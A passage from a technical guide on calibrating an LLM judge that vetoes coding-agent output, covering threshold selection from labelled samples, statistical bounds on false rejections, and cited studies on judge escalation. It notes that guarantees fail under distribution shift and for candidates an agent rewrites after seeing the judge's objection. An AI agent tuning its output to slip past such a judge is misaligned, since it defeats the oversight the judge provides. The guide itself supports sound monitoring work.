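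For code, the equivalent would be a separate call to check whether the requirement settles the point behind the judge's objection. For Candidate B, the call would check whether the requirement specifies what to do with a negative number of orders. If it doesn't, the team can let the test result stand or ask the author of the requirement. None of these studies tested this on code, so a team should try it in advisory mode first.

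### Setting a threshold on labelled candidates

A team can choose a threshold from its own records:

1. Run the judge in advisory mode on passing candidates from the current agent, and record each verdict with its confidence.
2. Draw a random sample and have developers label each candidate as correct or faulty without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Use *C_A* and *C_R* to decide the lowest acceptable veto precision, and set a limit on *r*.
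4. Start with the strictest threshold and lower it in steps. Stop at the first threshold for which the labels don't show that *r* is below the limit, and use the one before it.
5. Check the veto precision at that threshold on freshly labelled candidates before switching to blocking mode.

In step 4, the team has to allow for chance. If the true false-rejection rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no wrong vetoes among *n* correct candidates is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that is still plausible, called a one-sided 95% bound. The same reasoning applies to samples with one or two wrong vetoes.

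| Correct candidates labelled | Wrong vetoes seen | Upper bound on *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

A judge that rejects none of 100 correct candidates could therefore still have a false-rejection rate of 3%. At that rate, it would wrongly veto about 26 of 1,000 passing candidates if 11% of the 1,000 were faulty. If it caught 45 faults at the same threshold, its veto precision could be as low as 63%.

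The sample gives an even less precise estimate of *m*, the share of faulty candidates that the judge misses. To get 100 correct candidates, the team would label about 112, so only about 12 would be faulty. If the judge missed seven of those, the true *m* could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%.

The 95% bound stays valid when a team tests several thresholds from strict to lenient and stops at the first failure. The team can choose a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the team instead tries many thresholds in any order and picks the one with the best result, it will sometimes pick one that did well by luck.

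Li and colleagues chose thresholds from random samples of labelled pairs, aiming to stay within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy. When they used the accuracy loss measured in the sample, the loss on the remaining pairs exceeded the two-point limit 40% to 50% of the time. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the limit, the loss exceeded it about 5% of the time with 96 labels. Choosing a separate threshold for each type of material reduced this to 0.6%.

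Their pessimistic estimate subtracts a margin based on how much the results vary within the sample. If the cascade and GPT-6 are right and wrong on exactly the same labelled cases, there is no variation, so the margin is zero even when there are few labels. The bound in the table is safer in that case.

The settings must also stay fixed. When Li and colleagues asked JEV the same question as a choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A difference that large can move many candidates across a threshold, so changing the answer format or the version of the judge requires collecting new labels.

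*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025), cited by Li and colleagues, passes cases from one judge to another and formally guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. A guarantee based on labelled examples ordinarily requires later cases to resemble the labelled ones, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. It no longer holds if the project takes on a new kind of task or the team upgrades its coding agent, since a judge's error rates can change with the agent.

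A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for a particular group of cases. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the threshold came from a mixed sample with only 32 JudgeBench pairs. On new material, escalation gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. In a code project, the candidates that an agent rewrites after a veto are such a group, because the agent has already seen the judge's objection. A team that allows retries should label some of those candidates separately.
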